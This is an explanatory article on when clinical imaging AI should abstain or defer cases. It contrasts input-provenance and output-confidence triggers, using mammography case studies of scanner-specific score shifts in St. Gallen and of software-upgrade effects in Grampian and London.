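# Abstaining on untrustworthy inputs or on uncertain outputs in clinical AI

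## Two reasons for a clinical AI to hand over a case

Clinical AI for medical imaging takes an image, such as a mammogram or a chest X-ray, and returns a diagnosis, a risk score or the outline of an organ. Most of these systems are neural networks trained on thousands of images with known answers. A trained network produces an answer for any file in the right format. If it receives a scan from a machine it was never tested on, or an X-ray of the wrong body part, it still returns a diagnosis that looks like any other.

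A clinical AI abstains, or defers, when it withholds its answer on a case and passes the case to a human or to the ordinary workflow. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argued in *Second opinion needed* that this ability should be standard in medical software, and noted that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 lacked it.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides the reasons for abstaining into novelty and ambiguity. Novelty means that the case is too unlike anything in the training data. Ambiguity means that the model is unreliable on this kind of case even though the training data may include many of them, for instance because two conditions look alike on the image. An input trigger is a rule for abstaining based on the input's source, quality or distance from the training data, and an output trigger is a rule for abstaining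 when the answer has low confidence. Confidence here is a number computed from the model's output, and it can be high even when the answer is wrong.

### What abstention buys and what it costs

Suppose an AI reads 100 chest X-rays and gets 10 of them wrong. An abstention rule withholds 20 of its answers, 6 of which would have been wrong. The AI's coverage, the share of cases it answers, is now 80%. Its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it answers, falls from 10% to 5%, or 4 errors in 80 cases. A human has to read the 20 withheld X-rays, including 14 that the AI had right. Withholding 20 cases at random would have caught about 2 errors and left the selective risk at about 10%, so the drop to 5% comes entirely from selecting cases that the AI was more likely to get wrong.

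The 4 remaining errors are silent failures, meaning wrong answers that reach the clinician without warning. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) uses the term for cases that the classifier gets wrong and the confidence score fails to flag. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports that silent failures are common when a model moves to another hospital, because many of the wrong outputs there look at least as confident as the right ones.

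A "case" is usually a whole image or examination. An AI that draws outlines could also abstain on single pixels, but *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) warns that this may leave a human reviewer with scattered fragments, while abstaining on the whole image discards good outlines along with bad ones.

### Triggers on the input

The simplest input trigger checks the image file's header without analyzing the image. Medical images are usually stored in the standard DICOM format, whose header has fields for the scanner's make and model, the software version, the acquisition protocol and the body part. A provenance rule compares these fields with a list of what the hospital has validated and stops the case before the model runs if any value is not on the list. The rule needs no machine learning, and anyone can check why it stopped a case.

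It does need an accurate header. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) examined the series description field in 22,274 chest X-rays. The field gave the projection (frontal or side) in only 56.5% of them, and in 2.9% of those, relying on it would have meant treating a side view as a frontal one. *Automated Classification of Body MRI Sequence Type Using Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a file with "MRI Brain" in one field and "MRI Abdomen" in another. Scanner protocols fill in default values, and technologists don't correct them all on a busy day.

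Some header errors can be detected from the pixels. For example, a CT series can lose slices in transfer while its header still reports complete coverage. Avelar (2026) reproduced this problem with lung-screening scans in *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*. A fixed rule with no learned components compared only the pixels of two series, and it missed 1 of 360 views with artificial defects and none of 48 with real ones. Avelar recommends validating inputs outside the AI model where possible. Another option is to test whether the header matches the image. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) describes an MRI model that does this and that separated intact headers from severely corrupted ones almost perfectly.

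Image-quality checks also run before the diagnostic model and examine the pixels for blur, poor contrast, bad cropping or a missing view. Their detection rate depends on which defects their builders anticipated. Selby and colleagues' check found only 34% of poor-quality X-rays because it missed scratches and dead pixels. When they excluded images with those two faults, it found all the remaining poor-quality X-rays.

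Feature distance is also an input trigger, although it is computed later, partway through the diagnostic model. A neural network converts an image, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer converts the features into a score for each diagnosis. Developers can record where the training images lie in this space of features and then measure how far a new image lies from them, often as Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how widely the training images spread in each direction. This calculation uses the model's inner layers but not its diagnosis or its confidence in that diagnosis. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) makes the same distinction between "confidence-based" methods, which use the output layer, and "feature-based" methods, which do not.

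### Triggers on the output

Output triggers run last, after the model has produced an answer. The idea predates deep learning by half a century. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow, whose rule weighs the loss from an error against the loss from abstaining.

Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and c for abstaining. If the most probable diagnosis has probability p, answering has an average penalty of 1 − p, so abstaining is better when p is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes with c = 0.2. The system answers "diseased" if the probability of disease is above 0.8, "healthy" if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. If c is 0.5 or more, it never abstains, because the larger of two probabilities is always at least 0.5. Chow's rule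 is optimal if the probabilities are correct, but a neural network only estimates them.

The most common output trigger applies the rule directly to the network's highest class probability. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over all the classes, makes use of the rest of the output too. Take two images with three possible diagnoses. For the first the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and for the second 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The highest probability is the same, but the entropy is 1 bit for the first and 1.5 bits for the second, so an entropy rule would defer the second sooner. (With only two classes, both measures put cases in the same order.)

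A third approach compares several predictions for the same patient. Developers train a group of networks on the same data, or run one network many times with different random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), and the system abstains when the predictions vary widely. Kompa and colleagues illustrated the idea with 1,000 simple models of heart-disease risk, each fitted to a different random resampling of one dataset. Two patients had similar average predicted risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation of the predictions was 7.6 percentage points for the first and 15.3 for the second. A doctor would have reason to order more tests for the second patient before acting on the prediction.

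All of these rules depend on wrong answers tending to have lower confidence than right ones, which isn't always the case. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, 2026) tested deferral on intensive care data and found that it could make results substantially worse. The models attached high uncertainty to correct predictions and low uncertainty to incorrect ones, especially for rare conditions, so a rule that defers uncertain cases would refer correct predictions to the doctor and keep incorrect ones.

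### Why a class probability is no test of the image

A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 over the classes in its training data. They show how likely each class is relative to the others, assuming the image belongs to one of them, but they don't measure how plausible the image itself is. If malignant and benign lumps are equally common, and an image is twice as likely to arise from a malignant lump as from a benign one, the probability of malignancy is two thirds. The probability is also two thirds for a bizarre image that is a million times less likely to arise from either kind of lump, but still twice as likely to arise from a malignant one.

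Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* with a classifier for cats and dogs. It may confidently label a photograph of an airplane "dog" if the airplane happens to share whatever feature separates dogs from cats. They also found that ordinary, familiar images often produced high uncertainty merely because they contained several objects and had more than one correct label. The medical equivalent would be a faint, ambiguous shadow on a standard X-ray.

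This weakens Kompa and colleagues' hope that a model should report high uncertainty on data unlike its training set, such as data from a patient whose organs are mirrored. A model may do so, but the mathematics of a class probability doesn't require it.

Li and colleagues criticize feature distance just as strongly. Training encourages a network to learn only the features that separate its own classes, and a foreign image can have ordinary values for those features. When they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs hardly better than chance. They see no simple fix. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) are more hopeful in *CORE*. They split the features into a part that carries the classifier's confidence and a remainder, and found that the remainder contains a signal of membership in the training data that output scores miss. A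 provenance rule avoids this dispute because it does not depend on what the network has learned, but it is only as reliable as the header and the list it uses.

### What can change between training and use

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are data that differ significantly from what the model was trained on. The term is too broad for choosing a handover trigger. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sorts the differences by cause, and its key step is to separate the patient's anatomy from the image of it.

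In an acquisition shift, the same anatomy gives a different image because the scanner, its software or the protocol has changed. For example, researchers might develop a model on a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner and then release it to clinics with 1.5-tesla machines. If the image header records the change, a provenance rule can act on it. Bungert and colleagues treat image corruption as a separate category, covering damage to particular images such as motion blur, noise or wrong brightness. Corruption can happen on a fully validated scanner, where the provenance is in order and only a check on the pixels will detect the damage.

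Unseen forms of disease are harder to catch. Castro and colleagues use the term manifestation shift for disease that looks different in the body from the examples in the training data. The header is normal and the picture is sharp, so only feature distance and the output triggers are left to catch it. Bungert and colleagues simulated this by keeping certain kinds of skin lesion out of the training data. They ranked the answers by highest class probability and averaged the error rate over every possible level of coverage. The average was about 0.5% without any shift and 49% on the unseen lesion types. Technical papers often merge this problem with acquisition shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), for example, puts new scanners and new tumour shapes together under "conditional shift". That may be adequate for retraining a model, but when a system is deciding whether to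 abstain, the header can reveal a new scanner but not a new tumour shape.

A changed case mix, or prevalence shift, differs from all of these because every image may be familiar. If an AI detects 90% of diseased patients and clears 90% of healthy ones, a positive result is right 90% of the time in a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, but only about 32% of the time in a screening programme where 5% are ill. An input trigger that examines one image at a time cannot detect this shift. Output triggers become less reliable because their thresholds rest on probabilities that reflect the old mix, and *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) concludes that models need recalibration after such a change. If a hospital knows the new prevalence, it can correct the probabilities by arithmetic.

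Moving a model from one hospital to another usually involves several kinds of change at once. The patients may differ as well as the machines. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) notes that a child's chest X-ray is out-of-distribution for a model trained on adults, whichever machine took it.

### Familiar or foreign, right or wrong

A classifier can be right about an image unlike those it was trained on, and many of its errors occur on familiar images. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, therefore use separate labels for whether the input is an outlier and whether the classifier failed on it, which gives four combinations.

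| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | No trigger should fire; an abstention only costs time | An output trigger can act, if confidence is low |
| **Foreign input** | An input trigger fires and a correct answer is lost | An input trigger can act; an output trigger can too, if confidence is low |

Neither kind of trigger detects a confident mistake on a familiar image, except occasionally when the feature distance is large. Better provenance data will not help detect these mistakes.

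It is debatable whether a model should hand over the cases in the lower left cell, where the input is unfamiliar but the model's answer would be correct. Li and colleagues think that for mild changes, including images from another hospital, users may well prefer a model that handles the change to one that flags it. An input trigger that fires on every image from a new scanner will defer even the cases the model would have got right. For a disease that was absent from the training data, the cell is empty because the model has no correct label to give.

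A natural approach is to use both triggers. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, formalise this with two scores, each with its own threshold. The system first tests whether the input is familiar, then whether the answer is trustworthy, and answers only if the case passes both tests. Their version of selective risk counts every answer on an unfamiliar image as an error. This is reasonable if the image shows an unknown disease, but too strict if it comes from a new scanner and the model still reads it correctly.

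### One statistic with two uses

Researchers grade triggers by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the trigger's score correctly ranks two cases drawn at random, one from each of two groups. A value of 1 means the score separates the groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it ranks cases no better than chance.

Everything depends on which two groups. In OOD detection they are familiar and foreign inputs. In failure detection they are right and wrong answers. Take four images and a score on which higher means more trustworthy:

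- familiar, answered wrongly: 0.9
- familiar, answered rightly: 0.8
- foreign, answered rightly: 0.4
- foreign, answered wrongly: 0.3

Both familiar images score above both foreign ones, so the AUROC for OOD detection is 1. When the same scores are used for failure detection, the right answer scores higher in two of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

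Measured performance at failure detection tends to be modest. Chapagai and colleagues tested two chest X-ray models at the hospital that supplied the training data and at two external sites, and looked at the findings that the models had marked as present. In five of the six combinations of model and site, the best single score for separating correct findings from false ones was the margin, which is how far the model's output lay above its decision threshold. Its AUROCs in those five were between 0.65 and 0.69, meaning that a correct finding had a larger margin than a false one about two times in three.

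AUROC measures how well scores rank cases. It doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working system needs one. In the same study, one model still ranked patients with and without lung edema well at Stanford, with an AUROC above 0.82 for diagnosing edema. But at the threshold carried over from the first hospital, it detected 0.8% of edema cases, compared with 42% at the first hospital.

Pooling data from several hospitals can also make a score look better than it is. If one site has far more errors than the others, a score that only distinguishes between sites will appear to detect failures, even though it may not identify any of the wrong answers within that site. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) found that pooled and within-site results reward different behaviour in this way, using a related measure based on error rates at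 different levels of coverage.

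## One mammography AI on three makes of scanner

A breast screening programme may use several makes of X-ray machine and send all the images to one AI. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on 22,673 mammograms from the screening programme of the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The women were 50 to 69 years old and attended six sites in 2022 and 2023. Siemens machines produced 11,773 of the mammograms, Philips machines 5,764 and GE machines 5,136. The AI was ProFound AI, a commercial product from iCAD.

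Radiologists had already read all these images without the AI. In St. Gallen two radiologists read every mammogram, and if either sees an abnormality, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. This process found 115 cancers. Another 15 were interval cancers, which in this study means cancers diagnosed within a year of a mammogram that the radiologists had judged unsuspicious.

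Blum and colleagues then ran the AI on the stored images and simulated a programme in which the AI alone decided whom to recall. Hospitals could not lawfully work this way, and iCAD intends the product for use alongside a human reader. The simulation did not affect anyone's care, but it shows how well the AI performs by itself on each make of scanner.

### Low scores from one machine

The AI gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more suspicion of cancer. The median score was 10 on Siemens, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips. Two thirds of the Philips mammograms scored 4 or less. The gap remained after adjustment for the women's age, breast density, family history, earlier breast surgery and whether this was their first screening. The adjusted average score was 16.6 on Siemens, 15.8 on GE and 6.4 on Philips.

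On Philips scanners, the AI gave low scores to women with cancer as well as to healthy women, so the low scores could do harm. The median score for cancers that the radiologists had found was 75 on Siemens, 74 on GE and 28 on Philips.

The AI flags a mammogram as suspicious when its score reaches the operating threshold. Blum and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the Youden index, which is sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) plus specificity (the share of cancer-free mammograms left unflagged) minus 1. They first pooled all three devices, which gave a threshold of 23, and then repeated the calculation for each device separately.

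| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| **General threshold** | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Mammograms flagged | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed | 2 of 62 | 12 of 33 | 2 of 20 |
| **Device-specific threshold** | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Mammograms flagged | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed | 4 of 62 | 8 of 33 | 2 of 20 |

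At the general threshold, the AI missed 16 of the 115 screen-detected cancers, and 12 of those 16 were imaged on Philips scanners. It missed 36% of the cancers imaged on Philips scanners and 5% of those imaged on the other two makes.

These failures are silent because a score far below the threshold reads as a confident "normal". Suppose a mammogram with a cancer scores 12. On a Siemens machine that is close to the median, so it looks like a healthy woman's score, but on a Philips machine, where three quarters of mammograms score 6 or less, it is unusually high. A radiologist who sees only the number can't tell these cases apart. Deferring borderline scores won't help much either, because 8 of the 12 missed Philips cancers scored below 16.

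Blum and colleagues report that neither the programme nor its radiologists knew at first that the scores differed by device, and they worry that a radiologist reading alongside the AI could dismiss a suspicious finding because of a low score. Yet a list of scores sorted by machine is enough to show the difference between devices, without any cancer diagnoses.

### A threshold for each device

If Philips scores run low, an obvious fix is to lower the threshold for Philips. Device-specific thresholds of 16 for Philips, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens cut the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, about 1,340 fewer. Cancer detection barely changed. The AI caught four more screen-detected cancers on Philips and two fewer on Siemens, and it flagged 10 of the 15 interval cancers with or without the device-specific thresholds. The change therefore mostly saved work on Siemens and GE mammograms.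 Even 12.7% is twice the share that the programme's consensus conferences discuss now.

The AI remained weakest on Philips mammograms. Counting interval cancers, it flagged 27 of the 35 Philips cancers at its own threshold, while the two radiologists had found 33. Changing the threshold doesn't change how the AI ranks the mammograms. If some cancers score below many healthy mammograms, any threshold low enough to catch those cancers also flags the healthy women.

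Part of the shortfall, though, comes from the Youden index, which gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, whereas a screening programme may well consider a missed cancer worse than a false alarm. At a threshold of 16, the AI flagged only 8.4% of Philips mammograms, so a programme could lower the threshold without flagging a larger share than on Siemens.

Setting thresholds this way requires known cancers, which are scarce. *A practical work around for breast density distribution discrepancies between mammographic images* (Wagner, Cockmartin and colleagues, 2025) proposes matching percentiles for a similar problem with software that measures breast density. Each device gets the cut-off that selects the same share of women. On the Swiss scores, flagging 18.6% of mammograms on every device would put the Philips threshold between 6 and 16. Matching percentiles needs no diagnoses, but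 it assumes that the women scanned on each device are alike. Like a fitted threshold, it can't improve the order of the scores.

### What handing over the Philips mammograms would cost

A provenance rule could have deferred every Philips mammogram before the AI scored it. This would have deferred 5,764 mammograms, a quarter of the total, and caught 12 of the 16 cancers the AI missed. That is about 480 deferred mammograms for each missed cancer. A random quarter of all mammograms would have contained about 4 of the 16.

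For comparison, ordinary screening in St. Gallen finds about one cancer per 200 mammograms. The deferred mammograms would get the same double reading they get today, so the only loss would be the saving on one make of scanner.

The radiologists are certain to find the 12 cancers in this comparison, because a cancer counts as screen-detected in the study only if the radiologists found it. But all-human reading would again miss the two Philips interval cancers, both of which the AI flagged at the general threshold. The provenance rule therefore finds a net 10 more cancers, assuming that a flag from the AI would have led to a diagnosis.

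A narrower rule defers only the Philips mammograms with scores from 16 to 22, just under the general threshold. There are about 200 of them, and they contain 4 of the 12 missed cancers, so radiologists would read about 50 mammograms per cancer. The other 8 cancers are among the remaining 5,280 or so Philips mammograms that scored below 16, where radiologists would have to read about 660 per cancer. A programme short of radiologists might reasonably defer only the 200, but it would be accepting that the AI misses about a quarter of the screen-detected cancers on that machine.

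The rule that defers scores of 16 to 22 on one make of scanner uses provenance as well as the AI's output. Without knowing the make, the hospital would have to defer those scores on every scanner. At least a quarter of all mammograms scored 17 or more, and 18.6% scored 23 or more, so at least 1,450 mammograms fall in the 16 to 22 band. The extra 1,250 could contain at most 4 more missed cancers, because the AI missed only 2 on Siemens and 2 on GE.

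Deferring every make as a precaution wouldn't make sense either. Of 74 cancers on Siemens scanners, including interval cancers, the AI flagged 67 at the general threshold and the radiologists had found 62, although the AI also flagged far more healthy women. When Blum and colleagues excluded Philips but kept the general threshold, the AI alone detected 4.91 cancers per 1,000 mammograms and double reading detected 4.85.

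Blum and colleagues analysed only the scores, so their data can't show whether feature distance would have marked the Philips images as foreign.

### Abstentions nobody planned

The 22,673 mammograms remained after exclusions, and two of those exclusions amount to abstention by the software. One site's machine was incompatible with the AI until September 2023, which removed 4,256 mammograms. Another 485 failed to process because images were incomplete or for other technical reasons. These two groups make up 17% of the mammograms that the programme might have sent to the AI. Adding a Philips rule would have cut the AI's coverage from 83% to 62%.

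When the software can't read a scanner's files, the problem is obvious and staff will send the case to a radiologist. But the software opened the Philips files normally and returned scores. It checked only that it could read the files, which is a much weaker condition than performing well on them.

### How far to trust the numbers

The Philips scanners had only 35 cancers, including interval cancers. The AI's sensitivity on them at the general threshold was 65.7% (95% confidence interval 48% to 81%). The interval for Siemens was 82% to 96%. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Philips and Siemens, but the size of that difference is uncertain. The Philips cancer detection rate fell from 5.73 per 1,000 with double reading to 3.99 with the AI, which was not a statistically significant change.

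Another problem is that Blum and colleagues fitted and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, because they had too few cancers to split the data. The best cut-off in any sample tends to fall just below the score of some cancer in that sample, and it won't fit the scores of new cancers as well. The figure of 50 mammograms per cancer for the 16-to-22 band is therefore probably optimistic. The rule that defers all Philips mammograms has no fitted cut-off, although the choice of Philips also came from these data.

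Each site ran one machine at a time, so differences between sites could be mistaken for differences between machines. The radiologists' own detection rate also varied by machine, and Blum and colleagues had no clear explanation for it. Neither easily explains why the median cancer score was 28 on one machine and about 75 on the other two.

### The machine or the pairing

Two Swedish studies suggest that Philips images are not hard for AI. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, ran a different product, Lunit's Insight MMG, on 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital that used Philips MicroDose machines. The AI alone found 246 cancers and two radiologists found 250. Before the trial, the researchers set the AI's threshold using 6,625 older mammograms, all from Philips machines at two Stockholm hospitals,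 including the trial hospital.

Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, compared three AI systems on Philips and GE images from three Swedish regions. Age and breast density were similar across the sites. All three systems did better on Philips images. When the researchers set each system's threshold on Philips images and applied it to GE images, the systems detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers. When they set it on GE images and applied it to Philips images, the systems detected 11% to 33% more cancers, but false positives rose by 63% to 442%. Of the six kinds of mismatch the study simulated, a mismatch in manufacturer harmed performance most.

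The problem in St. Gallen therefore seems to come from the combination of this AI and this machine. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI was trained on too few Philips images, and they also mention image processing and positioning as possible causes. An iCAD executive told them that the company had trained the AI on about 6 million images, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

*Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) makes the training explanation plausible. The team trained networks to recognise dense breasts, an easier task than finding cancer, and varied only the make of machine in the training data. A network trained on Hologic images had an AUROC of 0.98 on new Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens and 0.56 on GE, little better than guessing. One trained on GE images scored 0.97 on GE and below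 0.70 on both other makes. Retraining the Hologic network on five separate sets of women changed its AUROC on Hologic images by less than 0.01, so luck in the choice of training images can't explain such drops. Training on a mixture of all three makes gave the best overall results, though performance was still lower on GE images.

### Studies in which performance held

Some commercial systems have done well in tests on several makes. The largest of these tests, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023), ran the AI system Mia on 275,900 mammograms from Hologic, GE, Siemens and IMS Giotto machines in Britain and Hungary. The researchers had set its thresholds beforehand on other patients. In a simulation where the AI replaced the second of two readers, cancer detection on every make stayed within the study's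 10% margin of ordinary double reading.

That simulation could hide poor performance by the AI, because the original human decision settled any case where the AI and the first radiologist disagreed. The AI's results on its own are more informative, and they were also steady across the three makes used in Britain, with sensitivity between 77% and 80% and specificity between 89% and 90%. Both were higher on the Giotto machines in Hungary. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to regional differences, but the data for each make came from a single centre, so the effect of the machine can't be separated from that of the location. Several of the researchers worked for Mia's developer, and the study included no Philips machines.

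Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, reached a similar conclusion about another product, Transpara. Its developer had trained it on images from four makes, including the two in the study. The AUROC was 0.93 on Siemens and 0.92 on Hologic. But the median scores differed, and at one shared threshold the AI caught 90% of cancers on Siemens and 82% on Hologic. It missed only 6 of the 33 Hologic cancers, so the difference could easily be chance. It could also be a mild version of the Swiss problem. The similar AUROCs don't rule that out, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

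These studies are good evidence that an AI can work across makes of scanner, but they don't show that a given AI will work on a make it wasn't tested on, such as Philips, which neither study included.

### Licence or local test

The simplest way to choose which devices a provenance rule accepts is to use the AI's licence. In St. Gallen the licence covered all three devices, so such a rule would have accepted every Philips mammogram, and the same 12 cancers would have been missed.

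Licences differ in how specific they are. NICE, which evaluates medical technology for the English health service, describes the product family in its *Regulatory information* as CE-marked, the European requirement for sale, and distinguishes versions by type of mammogram. The US regulator first cleared a rival product, SmartMammo Dx, in 2022 for Hologic machines and later extended the clearance to GE's Senographe Pristina, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA clears DeepHealth SmartMammo AI algorithm*. A hospital can copy a device-by-device clearance into its list, but the clearance doesn't include a threshold for the hospital's own machines.

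A list of the scanner makes in the training data would have been more useful, because it would have given the programme reason to doubt the AI on Philips scanners. But iCAD published no detailed breakdown, so the programme would have had to rely on an executive's description. Blum and colleagues want AI companies to disclose which machines their training images came from.

That leaves local testing, which the University of St.Gallen's *Neue Publikation in Insights into Imaging* recommends for each device before the AI goes into use. Finding enough cancers for such a test is difficult. Screening on Philips machines in St. Gallen detected 33 in two years. Schurz and colleagues reduced the number of mammograms needed, though not the number of cancers. They kept all 867 examinations of women with cancer from one year and only about five healthy examinations for each. After reweighting, these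 5,201 examinations gave nearly the same accuracy estimates as the full year's roughly 40,000.

The list should name scanner models, because a make is too broad. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (2024), a study of Norwegian screening, reports that an AI gave its top score to 94.8% of screen-detected cancers in Stavanger and 85.6% in Bergen. Both cities used GE machines, but Stavanger had the newer Pristina from 2018, while Bergen had only the Essential. A software upgrade can also shift the scores on an unchanged machine, so an entry may need renewal after one.

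Such a list can cover patients as well as machines. Dembrower and colleagues left 2,763 women with breast implants out of their trial because nobody had validated the AI for them. The trial protocol, Capio S:t Göran Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence in a Population-based Breast Cancer Screening* (2022), identified these women by the codes for the special views radiographers take of breasts with implants.

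## The same scanner maker after an upgrade

A list of validated scanners can go out of date even if the hospital never replaces a machine. The breast screening service of NHS Grampian, in north-east Scotland, used five mammography machines, all Hologic Selenia Dimensions. In a study published in 2023, researchers in Aberdeen ran the AI Mia on 55,916 examinations from these machines. Sharma and colleagues had tested Mia on Hologic and other makes, but nobody had evaluated it on this model.

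At the preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test data, compared with 5.4% for the first human reader. The developer then calculated a new threshold from 16,204 of the service's own examinations, which revealed that Mia's recall rate had jumped on four of the machines, on a different date for each. The image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software. Mia itself had not changed, but its monthly recall rate rose from between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrades to between 23.8% and 38.6% after. The first human reader never recalled more than 8% in a month, before or after the upgrades.

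With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%, which would have avoided about 16,000 recalls compared with the preset threshold. Mia flagged 277 of the 303 cancers in the test data, compared with 298 at the preset threshold and 261 found by the first reader.

The upgrade raised scores, so the extra errors were mostly false alarms, and a screening service would soon notice the added workload. On the Philips scanners in St. Gallen, the scores were too low and the AI missed cancers. An upgrade that lowered scores would also cause missed cancers, and staff are less likely to question a drop in recalls than a sharp rise.

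### Google's system on newer machines

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 women from five NHS screening services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. Results were similar on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. But the AI recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women imaged on Hologic's newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of the 77,840 imaged on its older Lorad Selenia.

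The team then ran the system at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, without letting its answers affect anyone's care. They had set the thresholds on historical data. After about two weeks, the AI's recall rate was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team's target was a rate at most 2 percentage points above the first reader's. After they adjusted the thresholds, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the first readers recalled 4.7% at both services. One service just met the target, and the other missed it by more than 3 points.

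The AUROC, calculated for each breast separately, was 0.98 in both the historical data and the London trial. The London figure is based on only 73 cancers, so a small loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed. The excess recalls probably had several causes. Kelly and colleagues mention newer machines, a different mix of cases and a change in the human readers' habits over the eight years between the historical data and the trial.

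Google's system did have input triggers. It excluded:

- images smaller than 3,000 × 2,000 pixels
- examinations with a missing view
- examinations with views beyond the standard four
- women with breast implants
- technical recalls, where the first human reader had asked for new images because of poor quality

In London, these checks and the study's other exclusions removed 1,612 of 10,878 examinations, or 15%. None of the checks or exclusions concerned the scanner's model or software, so they could not stop images from a newer machine. The rule on technical recalls also applies only after a human has looked at the images. The AI typically finished 18 minutes after the screening, and the first human reader finished about two days after the screening.

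### How a threshold fails while the ranking holds

Suppose an AI scores four healthy women at 5, 10, 20 and 25 and two women with cancer at 40 and 45. With a threshold of 30, it flags only the two women with cancer. A software upgrade then makes the images sharper and doubles every score. The healthy women now score 10, 20, 40 and 50, and the women with cancer score 80 and 90. Both women with cancer still score higher than all the healthy women, so the AUROC is still 1. But at a threshold of 30, the AI now also flags two healthy women. Raising the threshold to 60 makes it flag only the women with cancer again, though real scores don't all change in the same way.

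An output trigger doesn't help here. Suppose the system defers any case scoring within 5 points of the threshold. It defers the healthy woman when she scores 25 before the upgrade, but the upgrade raises her score to 50, far enough above the threshold that the AI flags her instead of deferring.

### What a rule for model and software version would have done

In Grampian, a rule that checked only the scanner's make would have accepted every examination. A rule that also checked the scanner's model would have stopped Mia at the start, because nobody had validated Mia on the Selenia Dimensions. After the service had calibrated Mia on the scanner's old software and added the Selenia Dimensions to its list of accepted machines, only a rule that also checked the software version would have flagged the upgrade.

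That rule would have deferred the 10,256 examinations from upgraded machines, 18% of the total, and sent them back to ordinary double reading. At the monthly rates on the new software, the AI would have flagged between about 2,400 and 4,000 of them. The rule would have avoided these recalls without anyone having to know in advance whether the upgrade mattered.

For Google's system, a rule based on scanner model would have deferred all 4,692 examinations from the Selenia Dimensions to human readers. The AI flagged about 510 of these, compared with the roughly 300 it would have flagged at its rate on the older scanner model. Humans would therefore have read all 4,692 to prevent about 200 excess recalls, which is hard to justify if a new threshold can prevent those recalls.

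A version rule also needs many entries. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected header data from 498 machines across the UK in 2023 and early 2024.

| Model | Machines | Software versions | Image-processing versions or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm Amulet | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| GE Essential | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| GE Pristina | 116 | 4 | 3 |
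| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | 126 | 7 | 4 |
| Hologic 3Dimensions | 155 | 4 | 5 |
| Siemens Inspiration | 43 | 6 | 10 |
| Siemens Revelation | 32 | 2 | 6 |

The table contains 36 combinations of model and software version. A national programme would have to test each one or defer its images, even though many upgrades probably make no difference to the AI. Manufacturers' release notes could help the programme decide which upgrades to test, but Mackenzie and colleagues found that the notes are not always comprehensive.

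A rule that compares version numbers works only if the numbers are correct, and the one behind the Grampian jump is uncertain. The Aberdeen researchers described an upgrade from 1.7 to 1.8, while Mackenzie and colleagues identify the new version as 1.10.0.412, which raised the X-ray dose for smaller breasts and offered a new treatment of the breast edge.

### Missing and misleading headers

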